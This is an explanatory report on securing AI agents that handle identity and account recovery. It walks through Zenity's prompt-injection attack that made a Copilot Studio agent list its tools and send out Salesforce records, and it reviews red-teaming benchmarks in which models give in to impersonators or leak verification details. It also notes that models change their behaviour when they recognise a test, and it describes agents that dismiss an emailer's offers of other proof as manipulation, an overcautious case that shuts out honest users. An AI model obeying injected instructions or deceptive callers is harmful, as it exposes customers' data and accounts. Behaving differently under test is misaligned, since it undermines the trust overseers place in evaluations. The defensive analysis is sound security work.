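If each user has to sign in, a colleague who asks the agent for a list of risky accounts gets only what their own role allows. If the tool uses the maker's credentials, the administrator who built the agent has already completed the sign-in that the directory server requires, perhaps months earlier. The log would presumably show the administrator's name beside every query.

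Microsoft (2026) gives the example of a support team member who builds a help-desk agent to answer questions using an internal database. The maker doesn't require a login, assuming that only colleagues will use the agent. Anyone with the link can then query the database through it. Microsoft says such agents are common in real organisations and that security staff rarely get a warning when someone creates one.

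Background agents legitimately need stored credentials. Microsoft presented one such agent, used by the consulting firm McKinsey, as a model use of Copilot Studio in an October 2024 video. It read requests in a customer-service inbox, looked up each customer's history and forwarded the request to the right consultant. Zenity Labs' *AgentFlayer* describes how researchers at Zenity, a company that sells security software for AI agents, built and attacked a simplified copy of the agent.

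The copy ran whenever an email arrived, no matter who sent it. It could search a file that matched customers with their representatives, read customer records in Salesforce and send email. The researchers first emailed it instructions to reply with the names of its information sources. They then had it list its tools. The list included the ones they had connected and a search tool that Copilot Studio uses internally.

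With those names, the researchers could give the agent exact instructions. One email made it return the whole file of customer representatives, which had about ten rows in the copy. Another made it return dozens of customer records from Salesforce in a single reply. No employee had to open a message or approve anything. Mitchell (2025) notes in *A Customer Service AI Agent Spits Out Complete Salesforce Records* that the records came from a test installation, so no real customer's data was exposed.

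Zenity Labs doesn't say whose credentials the copy used, but they were almost certainly those of the researchers who built it, because no user signs in when an email starts an agent. Anyone who could email the inbox could therefore use an employee's access to customer records.

Zenity reported the problem to Microsoft on 21 February 2025. Microsoft rated it critical, issued a fix on 24 April and paid a bounty of $8,000. The written account appeared in July, and Zenity presented the attack at the DEF CON security conference in August. By then, the original attack messages no longer worked. Zenity's tests suggested that the fix was mainly a filter that recognises prompt injection, and its researchers expect other wordings to get past it.

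Zenity's commercial interest warrants some caution. Office 365 for IT Pros' *Copilot Studio Agent Vulnerability to Prompt Injection* (2025) describes an instinctive suspicion of security researchers' reports but calls this one sobering, and Microsoft's rating and payment support that judgement. The figures for how many companies are exposed are weaker evidence, because an agent that strangers can contact may still have no access to anything sensitive. SecurityWeek reported that more than 3,000 Copilot Studio agents were reachable from the internet, and Mitchell reported that Zenity considered over 3,500 open to similar attacks.

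The filter depends on the attacker's wording, but the company could have set firmer limits based on the agent's job. The agent needed to email only the company's own consultants, so a rule against outside recipients would have kept the stolen records inside the company. Zenity Labs recommends restricting who can start an agent by email, but this suits internal inboxes better than one meant for customers. The company could also have limited each search to the customer whose request the agent was handling, so that one email could not retrieve dozens of customers' records. Software would then have to verify who the customer was, since a stranger could give any customer's name.

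### Changes to the defaults

By February 2026, according to a Microsoft post, tools in Copilot Studio used each user's own credentials by default, and a maker who switched to stored credentials received a warning. In the same post, Microsoft describes maker credentials as the default for "certain tools" without naming them, so administrators would be wise to check each tool.

A warning leaves the decision with the maker, who may not know what colleagues are allowed to see. A stronger control lets an administrator block maker credentials, but it took longer to arrive. Microsoft first promised general release for 30 October 2025, in a notice republished by itelio. A later notice on the same site gave 25 August 2026. Microsoft 365 Roadmap's *Block the use of maker-provided credentials for authentication* (2026) shows that a preview was due in September 2025, so some customers could probably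 use the control earlier.

Microsoft also planned a check that stops people from sharing an agent that relies on its maker's credentials. Microsoft 365 Roadmap's *Enforce safe sharing by detecting credential oversharing* (2026) listed September 2026 for its general release. This is a good compromise because makers can still use their own access while they build and test an agent, and the check applies before other people get that access.

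None of these changes would make an agent like McKinsey's safe, because it needs stored credentials to work. An organisation that wants such an agent should give it a separate account with only the permissions its job requires. An attacker who hijacks the agent then gets that account's access instead of an employee's.

### A general query tool and a narrow one

Most employees who ask an agent about a colleague want to know how to reach them. A developer can give the agent a tool that provides only contact details. In a hypothetical company of 5,000 staff, 12 are administrators, two of whom have no second factor. One version of the company's agent runs with an administrator's permissions and has a general query tool that can return 100 people per call. The other version has a tool that takes one colleague's full name and returns their department, office and work telephone number.

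| What an attacker wants | General query tool | Narrow lookup tool |
|---|---|---|
| The 12 administrators | 1 call | Not available |
| The 2 without a second factor | 1 or 2 more calls | Not available |
| Every employee's name | 50 calls | Only by guessing names |
| Contact details of one known person | 1 call | 1 call |
| Contact details of all 5,000 | 50 calls | At least 5,000 calls, with every name known |

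An attacker with the general tool can reduce 5,000 possible targets to two with a few questions. With the narrow tool, the attacker learns where a known person works and how to phone them. This could help with impersonation, but it doesn't show which accounts are worth taking over.

The software has to remove the other fields before the result reaches the model. If the tool returned the whole record and the company only instructed the model to mention three fields, someone might persuade it to reveal the rest. Developers should also check what data a permission gives access to. Petri's *Microsoft Entra Tightens Identity Governance As AI and Shadow IT Risks Grow* reports that Microsoft is changing a permission for reading basic user information because it also gave unintended access to application roles and licences.

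The choice of fields matters as much as their number. A job title such as "identity systems engineer" can reveal an administrator almost as clearly as the role itself. A manager's name is worse, because it gives the attacker another person to look up and Clorox's help desk was supposed to accept it as partial proof of identity. In Entra, Microsoft prevents guests (people from outside the organisation) from listing all users, but by default lets them read other people's managers and direct reports. Someone who can look up the people named in each answer can work through much of the organisation chart from a single name.

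### Rate limits and answers that confirm an account

Microsoft limits each user of its directory server to 100 calls a minute. At that rate, an attacker with the general tool could list all 5,000 people in the invented company in 30 seconds, and find the two weakest administrators in less than two seconds. Limiting calls gives almost no protection when one call can return the most damaging information.

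Limits work better with the narrow tool. At 100 calls a minute, an attacker who already had every name could collect all the contact details in 50 minutes, so that limit is still far too high. A limit of 20 lookups a day would be enough for most employees and would stretch the collection to 250 days. An attacker with ten stolen accounts could finish in 25 days, so the company should also watch the total across all users. MITRE recommends looking for queries that retrieve many accounts within a short time, so counting the people returned is more useful than counting calls.

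A search that accepts partial names can turn the narrow tool back into a general one. If typing "Sm" returns every Smith and Smythe, an attacker can list the staff by working through the alphabet. The tool should return a record only when exactly one person matches, and otherwise ask for more detail, such as a department, without showing the possible matches. This makes lookups harder for employees who have forgotten how to spell a surname.

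An agent can reveal who works at a company even when it refuses a request. If it answers "no such employee" to one name and "I can't share that" to another, it has confirmed that the second person works there. This usually matters little when the users are logged-in colleagues, who could find out anyway. It matters much more in a chat for people who are locked out, because anyone can use it. Many companies form email addresses from first and last names, so an attacker could try thousands of likely addresses and keep the ones the agent confirms.

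A recovery chat can avoid this by replying to every address that a link is on its way if the address belongs to an account. The software, rather than the model, has to produce that reply, with the same delay whether or not the account exists. If the model's input shows whether the account exists, its wording may reveal it. An honest user who mistypes their address will wait for a link that never arrives, so the chat can repeat the address as typed and ask them to check it, which reveals nothing about the account.

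## Tests of whether models keep to identity-check rules

A company can give an agent account tools and rely on an instruction such as "verify the customer before changing anything" instead of restricting the tools themselves. This controls access only if the model follows the instruction with every caller, including those who try to talk it into an exception. Researchers have measured how often models follow such instructions.

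### How a customer-service test works

*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) introduced the design that many of these tests follow. A language model plays a customer, using a private description of who the customer is and what they want. The agent has a written policy and tools that read and change a database. After the conversation, a program checks that the database matches the only correct final state and that the agent's replies included any information the customer needed. The agent passes only if both checks succeed.

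In τ-bench's fictional online shop, the policy requires the agent to authenticate each customer by finding their account from an email address, or from a name and postcode. This rule exists only in the written policy, and the tool for exchanging a delivered order checks the order, the new items and the payment method, but not the requester's identity. The rule is weak even when the agent follows it, because anyone who knows a customer's email address can pass, as in ServiceNow's chat.

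An agent can pass without following the policy. Yao and colleagues acknowledge that an agent could process a return without the required confirmation and still pass. By the same logic, an agent that skips authentication would pass if the customer were genuine.

Yao and colleagues also measured consistency. GPT-4o, then a leading model, completed about 61% of the shop tasks on a single try, but its chance of completing the same task eight times in a row was only about 25%. Honest customers need the agent to work every time, but because an attacker needs it to fail only once, security researchers estimate the chance that at least one of k attack attempts succeeds, called pass@k. If c of n recorded attempts succeeded, the estimate is 1 − C(n−c, k)/C(n, k), where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts from n.

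*MUA-RL* (2025) describes a successor, τ²-bench, that adds 114 telecom tasks in which the customer can also use tools. Customers often do the same in real technical support.

### Hostile customers in 2025

The customers in τ-bench don't plan to deceive anyone, but *Effective Red-Teaming of Policy-Adherent Agents* (Nakash, Kour and colleagues, 2025) adapted the benchmark into a security test with 20 airline tasks and 30 shop tasks. The airline customers wanted something the policy forbade, such as cancelling a ticket that did not qualify for cancellation. For the shop tasks, the researchers added a rule that the agent must authenticate customers before sensitive actions, and gave it a tool for doing so. An attack succeeded only if the agent carried out the forbidden action.

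The attacker was a group of models. One picked out the relevant parts of the policy, others planned a false story and decided which facts to leave out, and another held the conversation. The models had the full policy, which a real attacker might not have. The researchers ran each task four times.

| Model running the agent | Airline, 1 attempt | Airline, within 4 | Shop, 1 attempt | Shop, within 4 |
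|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 70.0% | 85.0% | 2.5% | 6.7% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 71.3% | 80.0% | 15.8% | 26.7% |
| Llama 3.3 | 67.5% | 90.0% | 18.3% | 30.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 53.8% | 85.0% | 16.7% | 33.3% |
| Qwen2.5 | 80.0% | 100.0% | 31.7% | 46.7% |

The models followed the authentication rule much better than the airline's rules, probably because that rule was simple and came with its own tool. GPT-4o's 2.5% attack success rate is based on only three successes in 120 attempts, so the exact rate is uncertain, but a login page that let in one impostor in 40 would be unacceptable.

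Nakash and colleagues also tried three defences that changed only the agent's prompt. Telling the model that the policy outranked the customer's requests did little. Repeating the policy before every reply helped, and repeating only the relevant parts helped more. Even with the best defence, the attacks' average success rate within four attempts was above 80%. This figure probably comes from the airline tasks, since no model did that badly on the shop tasks.

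### The 2025 red-teaming competition

Gray Swan, an AI security company, ran a much larger test with the UK AI Security Institute from 8 March to 6 April 2025. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports that almost 2,000 people competed for $171,800 in prizes by trying to make agents break their rules. They made about 1.8 million attempts against 22 models in 44 scenarios. More than 62,000 of these attempts, or about 3.4%, succeeded.

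The organisers also counted success per session, which could include several attempts. Direct attacks through the chat succeeded in 5.7% of sessions and indirect prompt injection in 27.1%. For forbidden actions, the rates were 4.2% and 36.8%. A support agent that read strangers' tickets in 2025 was therefore probably more vulnerable to attacks in the tickets than to attacks from the person in the chat.

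The organisers then built a benchmark from 4,700 of the successful attacks and ran it on 19 models. With one attack per scenario, the models broke the rules in 20% to 60% of scenarios. Within 10 to 100 attacks per scenario, most models broke the rules in nearly all scenarios. More capable models were not consistently safer. The failure rates are higher than a new attacker could expect, because the organisers had selected attacks that worked. But real attackers can copy successful methods too, and many of the attacks worked on several models.

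### How far the rates had fallen by late 2026

The 2025 figures are out of date, at least for the best models' resistance to planted text. *Prompt Injection Robustness* summarizes test results for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview on 19 scenarios from the same benchmark. Attacks on Mythos Preview succeeded 0.1% of the time on the first attempt and almost never within 100 attempts. The first-attempt rate for Claude Opus 4.6, an earlier model, was about 18%.

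Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), published in September for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, uses a newer Gray Swan benchmark with 37 scenarios and 1,804 attacks. Fable 5.1 failed 0.1% of the time on the first attempt, 0.7% within 10 attempts and 1.0% within 15. The best model from another developer failed 9.2% of the time within 15 attempts, and most failed between 24% and 53% of the time, so a company's choice of model makes a large difference.

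Those attacks were fixed in advance, but Anthropic also reports results from an automated attacker that had practised on the same 40 programming tasks against earlier Claude models. It made 200 attempts at each task. Without Anthropic's additional detectors for prompt injection, 9.26% of attempts against Fable 5.1 succeeded, and at least one attempt succeeded in 31 of the tasks. Against Claude Sonnet 5, an older and smaller model, 0.3% of attempts succeeded, spread across 7 tasks. A company that upgrades to a newer model may therefore weaken a rule that exists only in its prompt.

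Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test. Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.2 on 9 November (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) reports Anthropic's finding that awareness of being tested shaped a choice by the model in 43% of behavioural audit transcripts. cheema notes that Anthropic doesn't estimate whether this made the model look safer or less safe. The audits were not specifically about identity checks, but a model may also treat any simulated caller differently from a real one.

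The steepest falls also concern planted text, which an impersonator doesn't need. An impersonator at a help desk instead makes a claim of authorisation that can't be verified. Anthropic reports in its September card that Mythos 5.1, the same underlying model as Fable 5.1, accepts such claims somewhat more readily than Claude Opus 5 does.

### Identity checks in the 2026 tests

*KC-Bench* (Lyu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) includes a set of shop tasks in which simulated customers give an email address that matches an account and a name that does not. The policy requires the email address, name and postcode to agree. Nine models handled between 12% and 73% of these cases correctly. To pass, an agent had to both notice the mismatch and protect the data, so some failures may have been harmless. Lyu and colleagues conclude that real systems need authentication and permission checks that do not depend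 on the model's reasoning.

Agents find it harder to refuse impersonators who can reply to them. *DUMA-Bench* (Aleksandrov, Kochnev and colleagues, 2026) included a support desk where people sought refunds or a change of email address without proper verification. Attacks succeeded 4.0% of the time without a simulated customer and 16.9% with one. These rates are rough because the support desk had only three tasks, one of them with a genuine customer. Across all eight of the benchmark's domains, the rate with a simulated user ranged from 8.6% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 79.3% for GPT-5-nano. Newer models have since replaced those tested.

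*VAmoS Bench* (Meyer, Shayegan and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest evidence on whether models follow rules in prompts. It tested telephone agents at an invented bank, which were instructed to ask callers for the last four digits of their card, their name, and their address or telephone number. An agent could look up the account to check the answers but had to reveal nothing until they matched. Eleven voice systems handled each scenario three times, for 33 calls per scenario.

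The agents were good at resisting direct attempts to skip verification. They handled 29 to 33 of the 33 calls correctly, depending on whether the caller claimed special authority, said they had already passed, or tried prompt injection. They were much worse at withholding information, so an agent could refuse to change an account but still help the caller pass on the next attempt. They handled only 11 to 13 of the 33 calls correctly when callers repeatedly failed verification, asked which detail was wrong, or tried to get the name or address on file.

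Two months later, the same group built the identity check into the software. In *VAmoS Part Deux* (Meyer, Shayegan and colleagues, 2026), the agents worked for an electricity company, and no account tool worked until the caller passed verification. The verification tool reported whether the details matched and how many attempts remained, but not which detail was wrong. The model could still guess aloud, but it had no record to leak. After verification, the tools used only the verified account, even if the model named another, so a caller could not verify their own identity and then have the agent change a colleague's account.

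Agents respected the access restriction on 99.0% of these calls. The callers were genuine customers, some of them angry, so the figure doesn't measure resistance to impersonators. The other 1% were not necessarily breaches, since the software would still have refused access to the account.

A company could also have another model check the agent. *The Verifier Tax* (2026) describes a verifier that reviews each proposed tool call and must reject database changes until the customer's identity is confirmed. It must approve searches, because the agent needs them to find the account, so the agent would still have the kind of information that the bank's agents leaked. The verifier may catch some of the agent's mistakes, but it is also a model following a prompt and could make mistakes of its own.

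Passing an automated security test is weak evidence that an agent keeps to identity-check rules. *GreyZone* (2026) reports that four automated attack services together covered only 18 of 46 attack scenarios in ten applications. A company that passes one service's test may still have a weakness that the test missed.

### What repetition does to a low failure rate

If each attempt independently succeeds with probability p, all n attempts fail with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, so at least one succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

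| Success rate per attempt | 3 attempts | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 14% | 40% | 99% | Almost 100% |
| 1% | 3% | 10% | 63% | Almost 100% |
| 0.1% | 0.3% | 1% | 10% | 63% |

An attacker who can try 100 times will probably get past an agent that correctly refuses 99% of impersonators. If the agent wrongly accepts only 0.1%, the attacker needs about 1,000 attempts for the same chance, which software can easily make.

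However, repeated attacks succeed less often than they would if each attempt were independent. GPT-4o's 70% failure rate on the airline tasks would then imply a 99% chance of at least one successful attack in four attempts, but Nakash and colleagues measured 85%. The 9.26% rate against Fable 5.1 would imply at least one success on practically all 40 programming tasks within 200 attempts, but nine had none. These averages combine tasks that are easy to attack with others that are very hard, where repeated attempts help little.

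The formula can therefore overstate the risk to a particular task. This gives a company limited reassurance, because an attacker can look for a task that is easy to exploit and attack it repeatedly. The average understates the risk to that task, since an attack that succeeds 1% of the time overall might work half the time on one badly protected action.

Attackers also learn from failed attempts. VentureBeat describes a test in which Promptfoo, a company that tests AI systems, tried to get around the safety rules of OpenAI's GPT-5.2. The success rate rose from 4.3% at baseline to 78.5% in conversations with several turns. Successful methods can also spread, as they did on Telegram during the Instagram attacks, and the original success rate is then a poor guide to whether the next attempt will work.

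### What attempt limits change

The electricity company's agents allowed three failed verifications before a lockout. If an impersonator had a 1% chance of passing each time, this limit would keep the overall chance to about 3%, compared with 63% over 100 attempts. A limit therefore reduces the risk more than most improvements to the prompt.

But a limit per account helps less if the attacker will accept any account. If 1% of attempts succeed, three attempts on each of 1,000 accounts would yield about 30 successes. As with directory lookups, the company also needs to track total attempts across all accounts, and to slow or pause recovery when failures rise sharply. Attackers could easily evade a count based only on internet address, since they can rent many addresses.

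Putting the identity check in software makes a strict limit on failed attempts practical, because a wrong postcode sent to a verification tool is easy to count. If the rule exists only in the prompt, a failed attempt at persuasion may look like ordinary conversation and go uncounted, and the attacker can keep arguing or open a new chat.

An attacker can deliberately trigger a lock to keep the owner out. The electricity company's callers could still ask for a human after a lock. This helps honest customers, but it also helps impersonators unless the human's tools enforce the same check.

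### Whether a suspicious model adds protection

There are good reasons to train models to recognise suspicious requests. A program that compares two addresses cannot detect that a caller's story has changed, or that a request to categorise a ticket has become one to copy a confidential ticket. The bank's agents usually resisted direct pressure, and the best models now reject almost all of the planted instructions in standard tests. This protection matters most against attacks like Costello's planted ticket, which passed every permission check.

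Agents that are suspicious of manipulation can also shut out honest people. In *Agents of Chaos* (2026), two agents recognised an email as an attempt at manipulation and refused to comply. They never seriously considered that the sender's claim might be genuine, and they dismissed the sender's offers of other proof. They were right to refuse proof that the sender controlled, but a real employee who had lost a phone might write a similar email.

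The evidence supports using a model as an extra safeguard, but not relying on a prompt to enforce access rules. Code can fail too, as Instagram's missing check showed, but a developer can test directly whether a reset service rejects an unconfirmed address. Seeing a model refuse many improper requests doesn't give the same assurance. A company can still let the model refuse requests or send them for review, while the software prevents it from waiving the identity check. The model may then delay a legitimate customer by mistake, but a caller who deceives it still has to pass the check to get into the account.

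## Rules for account recovery: the NIST standard applied to an AI assistant

Even if software enforces an identity check on everyone, the check has to be the right one. Instagram's recovery chat asked for an emailed code, but the code proved nothing about who owned the account. NIST's *Digital Identity Guidelines*, volume SP 800-63B-4 (Temoshok, Fenton and colleagues, 2025), sets out which checks count as proof for logins and account recovery. It replaced a version from 2017.

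### Whom the standard binds

The standard binds US federal agencies, except in their national security systems. Private companies and state governments can choose whether to follow it, so Meta was free to design Instagram's recovery differently.

The parent volume, NIST's *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025), does not explicitly cover how programs authenticate to each other or how they call other services on a person's behalf. The recovery rules therefore cover what a locked-out person must prove, but not which credential an agent should use to contact the recovery service.

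### Four ways back into an account

Under NIST's rules, someone who has forgotten a password but can still log in another way is adding a new login method, not recovering the account. The standard recognises four recovery methods for people who have no other way to log in.

The account holder can save a recovery code in advance, for example on paper. The code must contain at least 64 random bits, which makes guessing it impractical, and it works only once. The service stores the code scrambled, so a thief who copies the database does not get usable codes.

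The service can also send a code to an address already on the account. This code needs only six digits, so the service must limit wrong guesses and let the code expire. An attacker who gets ten guesses at a six-digit code has a 1 in 100,000 chance of success. The code lasts at most 10 minutes if sent by text message or telephone, 24 hours by email, 21 days by post within the contiguous United States, and 30 days by post elsewhere.

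Account holders can also name trusted people to receive codes for them, and these codes may last a day longer. Finally, a service that has already done identity proofing, which links an account to a real person through documents or other evidence, can repeat part of it.

The requirements become stricter as the account's login becomes stronger. NIST grades logins by authentication assurance level (AAL), from 1 to 3.

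| Strongest login the account supports | What recovery requires |
|---|---|
| One factor, such as a password (AAL1) | One recovery code, by any of the three code methods |
| Two factors (AAL2) | Two codes obtained by different methods, or one code and a login factor that still works, or repeated identity proofing |
| Two factors, including a cryptographic key that nobody can export from its device (AAL3) | The same as AAL2 for most accounts with identity proofing |
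| AAL3, with identity proofing at the highest level | A match with the face, fingerprint or other biometric sample from the original in-person session |

Sending one code by email and another by text message would not satisfy the two-factor rule, because the service sends both and they count as the same method. The rule is sensible because someone holding the owner's unlocked phone can often read both codes.

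The standard also lets a service offer its own recovery method, such as "interaction with a CSP agent", if it analyses the risk and documents the method. A CSP, or credential service provider, is the organisation that manages the logins, and the agent is presumably a human representative. The requirements in the table still apply, so a company cannot let a chat assistant decide who owns an account from a conversation alone. The conversation can add to the listed proof but cannot replace it.

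NIST mentions chatbots as one use of AI in identity systems, and it applies requirements to every such use. According to a law-firm summary on Mondaq, the August 2024 draft would have made organisations disclose how they trained their models, how often they updated them and how the models performed in tests. These disclosures could help a customer assess the model, but they would not have revealed that Instagram's address check was missing, because that flaw was in other software.

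### Notices to the account holder

After every recovery, NIST requires the service to send a notice to all the email addresses, telephone numbers and apps registered for notices. The service must support at least two notification addresses per account. The notice must explain what to do and whom to contact if the recipient did not request the recovery.

A thief who has broken into the owner's email account could get the recovery code and delete the warning. If the only other notification address is a postal one, Temoshok and colleagues require the service to send a letter as well. The letter will probably arrive too late to prevent the takeover, but the thief cannot delete it.

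### The Instagram procedure rebuilt

When an account holder adds a recovery address, the standard requires the service to send a code there and receive the correct reply before storing the address. The reply shows only that the person can read messages at that address. A careless developer could confuse this check with Instagram's procedure, in which the assistant sent a code to an address the visitor had just supplied.

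NIST's wording rules out Instagram's procedure. The standard uses "subscriber" for the account holder and "claimant" for someone who hasn't yet proved that they hold the account. A subscriber adds addresses, and a claimant chooses which of those addresses receives the recovery code. However, the paragraph on adding an address does not explicitly require the subscriber to be logged in, and it would be safer if it did.

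Instagram's procedure could follow these rules and still begin in a chat. The model would explain the options and collect the request, and a separate recovery service would do everything that affects access.

| Step | What the model does | What the recovery service does |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Request | Explains the procedure and passes on the username | Looks up the account and its stored addresses |
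| 2. Choice | Directs the person to the service's own page | Offers the stored methods, such as "email" or "text message" |
| 3. Code | Explains where to look for it | Sends it to the stored address and starts the time limit |
| 4. Check | Nothing, and never receives the code | Checks the code, counts wrong guesses and requires a second proof if the account has two factors |
| 5. New password | Nothing | Accepts the password, cancels the code and sends the notices |
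| 6. Result | Explains what to do next | Tells the model only whether recovery succeeded |

The model's tool accepts only a username. It has no field for a destination address or the result of a check, so even an attacker who controlled every word the model wrote could not supply either.

The lookup in the first step would have stopped the Instagram takeover. The service would have taken the address from its own records and sent the code to the owner, so the attacker would have had no code to enter. The attacker's false location would not have helped, because the procedure does not treat location as proof of identity.

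The address comparison that Meta promised to repair would also work, but a lookup fails more safely. If a programmer forgets the comparison, the system sends the link to whatever address it received, as Instagram's did. Without the lookup, the system has no address to send the link to, and someone will notice as soon as an honest user tries to recover an account.

A lookup is reliable only if the stored address is correct. If visitors can add an address without logging in, an attacker can add their own and then recover the account through the ordinary process. The agent that serves locked-out people should therefore have no tool for changing contact details.

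The rebuilt procedure would not stop someone who already controls the owner's mailbox, unless the account has a second factor. It also would not stop an attacker who starts a recovery, then calls the owner posing as support staff and asks for the code. The message with the code can warn the owner never to share it, but some people will share it anyway.

Letting the agent help lock an account is safer than letting it help unlock one. Under the standard, someone can report a lost or stolen login method by proving one factor, even if the account normally requires two. Temoshok and colleagues reason that leaving a compromised login method active usually does more harm than cancelling a good one by mistake. The recovery service should still verify the one factor, or anyone could use the agent to lock out other people.

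### When an address or second factor changes

The owner of an account that already has two factors must log in with two before adding another. The service must then notify the owner through a separate channel. The login requirement would have prevented a caller who had only spoken to a help desk, as Clorox alleges happened in its case, from registering a new phone.

The standard is less complete on changes of notification address. It recommends letting users update their notification addresses once they have logged in at the required strength. Its section on notices gives account recovery and new login methods as examples of events that require a notice, but does not mention a changed address. A thief who got in once could replace the owner's addresses and receive any later warnings. A company should therefore send a notice to the old address when it changes, and keep sending notices there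 for some time.

A waiting period gives the owner time to respond, but Temoshok and colleagues set no minimum. A company could, for example, wait seven days before letting anyone use a new address to reset a password, so that an owner who still reads mail at the old address can object. A travelling owner might miss the notice, so a longer wait protects more people, but it also keeps more honest users out. People who can use a code sent to an existing address don't need to wait.

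An objection from the old address should freeze the change and send it to a reviewer, not cancel it automatically. The owner may be replacing the address because a thief controls the old mailbox, and then the objection would come from the thief.

Some takeovers will succeed despite the wait, so the company should be able to reverse them. It could keep the previous addresses, second factor and username for a month and prevent anyone else from claiming the username. This would have helped the Instagram owners whose usernames attackers took, but it would not help where attackers had already read private messages. The reversal procedure also needs protection, because a thief can report an account as stolen as easily as its owner can. For this reason, NIST requires organisations to guard their complaint procedures against identity fraud.

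Administrators need stricter recovery rules than NIST's, because NIST's rules depend on how strong an account's login is and not on what the account can do. An administrator and a new employee who both log in with two factors can recover their accounts the same way.

A company can have the recovery service refuse any request from the agent to recover an administrator's account. The service should look up the account holder's role in the directory, because an impersonator would claim to be an ordinary employee. Administrators would instead recover their accounts in person or with the approval of two colleagues. The same rule should cover anyone who can reset an administrator's password.

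### What a strict check costs honest users

Some account owners lose every means of recovery. They may have left the job that provided their email address, changed their telephone number and never saved a recovery code. If the service never proofed their identity, the standard gives them no way back into the account. It tries to prevent this by recommending that services encourage people to keep at least two login methods, and by requiring services to accept at least two recovery addresses. An AI assistant could remind people to set these up while they can still log in.

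Even a good check refuses some honest users. Suppose a service receives 1,000,000 recovery requests, of which 0.1% are fraudulent, and its check stops 99% of the fraudulent requests but also refuses 2% of the honest ones. The service then lets through 10 of the 1,000 fraudulent requests and refuses 19,980 of the 999,000 honest ones.

The service refuses about 20 honest people for every thief it stops. A refusal is therefore weak evidence of fraud, and the service should not treat everyone it refuses as a criminal.

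Suppose a stricter check stops 99.9% of the fraud but refuses 5% of honest users. It would allow only 1 takeover but refuse 49,950 honest people. For each of the nine takeovers it prevents, it refuses an additional 3,330 honest people, so it is worthwhile only if a takeover does at least 3,330 times as much harm as a refusal. That seems unlikely for most personal Instagram accounts, though being locked out can be very costly for someone who runs a business through one. It seems much more likely for an administrator's account, which may give access to a whole company's systems. A company also has few administrators, so the stricter check would refuse few people.

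These figures assume a constant number of attacks. If thieves learned of a weakness and sent ten times as many fraudulent requests, the original check would let through 100 takeovers, while the number of honest users refused would hardly change.

### Documents, face checks and human reviewers

The identity-proofing volume of NIST's *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025) allows an automated system that inspects identity documents to accept up to 10% of fraudulent documents and reject up to 10% of genuine ones. These limits apply to only one step, and full identity proofing adds others, such as checking the details against official records. A service can offer another route to the people it refuses, but each of the usual options has weaknesses.

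A genuine passport may also fail to prove that someone owns an account. If Maria Lopez registered under a nickname, a passport with her legal name won't connect her to the account. Document checks work best for banks, employers and government services, which already know their users' legal names.

Face checks can link a person to a document or an earlier sample. NIST allows a false match in at most 1 of 10,000 comparisons between different people, and a false rejection in at most 1 of 100 comparisons of the same person. No demographic group's error rates may be more than 25% worse than the overall rates.

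The limit is much looser for deliberate deception. A remote check may accept just under 7% of attempts to fool it, for example with a mask or a photograph. An attacker can also bypass the camera and feed forged video directly into the system. NIST requires defences against this but acknowledges that checks for a live person and a physically present document cannot stop every such attack. A social network could compare a visitor's face with photographs on the account, but an attacker could download the same photographs to make the forgery.

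The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a US advocacy group, opposed repeated remote face checks in its comments on an earlier draft of the guidelines. It argued that face recognition had produced biased results and that AI was making biometrics less reliable as proof of identity. The final guidelines still permit face checks but offer an alternative without biometrics at the middle level of identity proofing. EPIC's argument about AI is especially strong for account recovery, because the attacker chooses the target and can prepare a forgery of that person's face.

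Human reviewers can help people for whom automated checks work badly, including disabled people, homeless people and victims of identity theft. NIST calls these reviewers trusted referees and requires services to train them, test them every year and record the reasons for their decisions. A referee can also consider a statement from someone who knows the applicant and has proved their own identity. But attackers can deceive reviewers, as they have deceived help-desk workers. They can also bribe reviewers, so NIST requires controls against collusion by staff.

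Suppose everyone refused by the original check goes to a human reviewer, who approves 5% of the thieves and refuses 10% of the honest users. The company could also make the people the reviewer approves wait a week while it sends notices to every old address. Suppose those notices let the real owners stop 80% of the remaining thieves.

| Procedure | Takeovers | Honest users refused |
|---|---|---|
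| No check | 1,000 | 0 |
| Original check | 10 | 19,980 |
| Stricter check | 1 | 49,950 |
| Original check, then human review | About 60 | About 2,000 |
| Original check, human review and a week's wait | About 20 | About 2,000 |

Human review restores access to about 18,000 honest people but lets in about 50 more thieves. Most successful thieves now get in through this fallback, so improving the reviewers' decisions would prevent more takeovers than improving the original check. Adding the wait prevents about 40 of those takeovers but delays the 18,000 honest people by a week. That seems reasonable for a personal account, but an employee who cannot work for a week may need a faster route, such as showing identification to a manager in person.

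The reviewer's software should enforce the wait and the notices. The model can collect documents and explain the delay, but it should have no tool for approving the case.

A company can replace these invented rates with its own measurements. NIST recommends tracking recovery attempts, suspected and confirmed fraud, complaints, and the time taken to resolve them. It also recommends adjusting the identity-proofing failure rate for suspected fraud, because identity proofing is supposed to reject impostors.

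## Delegated access: giving the agent only the requester's permissions

NIST's recovery rules are for people who cannot log in, but most employees who ask an agent for help can, so the identity system already has a record of what each of them may see and change. If the agent has only the requester's permissions, which security engineers call delegated access, no request can make it exceed them. Microsoft's read-only directory server depends on delegated access, and ServiceNow's agents use it by default.

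### When an agent is a confused deputy

In *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security*, permissions form a graph. Its points are people, programs, files and databases, and an arrow from one point to another means that the first may access or influence the second. If R is the set of all arrows, an agent is a confused deputy when three conditions hold:

1. (user, target) ∉ R: the person who gave the instruction may not access the target.
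2. (agent, target) ∈ R: the agent may access it.
3. The agent accesses the target on that person's instruction.

Suppose an employee asks for everyone's salary, and the agent, which may query the personnel database, returns the list. The employee has logged in properly and the agent does what the employee asked, so neither a login check nor a filter for prompt injection would find anything wrong. The paper classes this as a failure of "source authorization", but its formal definition requires only that instructions come from an authenticated source, and the employee is one. Software that checked only this would let the query through, so it must also check whether this employee may use this database.

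The definition leaves out two of Costello's attacks on ServiceNow. In one, the administrator who asked about the planted ticket already had permission to read the confidential one. In the other, BodySnatcher, ServiceNow treated the attacker as an administrator, so a permission check would have used the administrator's permissions instead of the attacker's.

### The overlap of three sets of permissions

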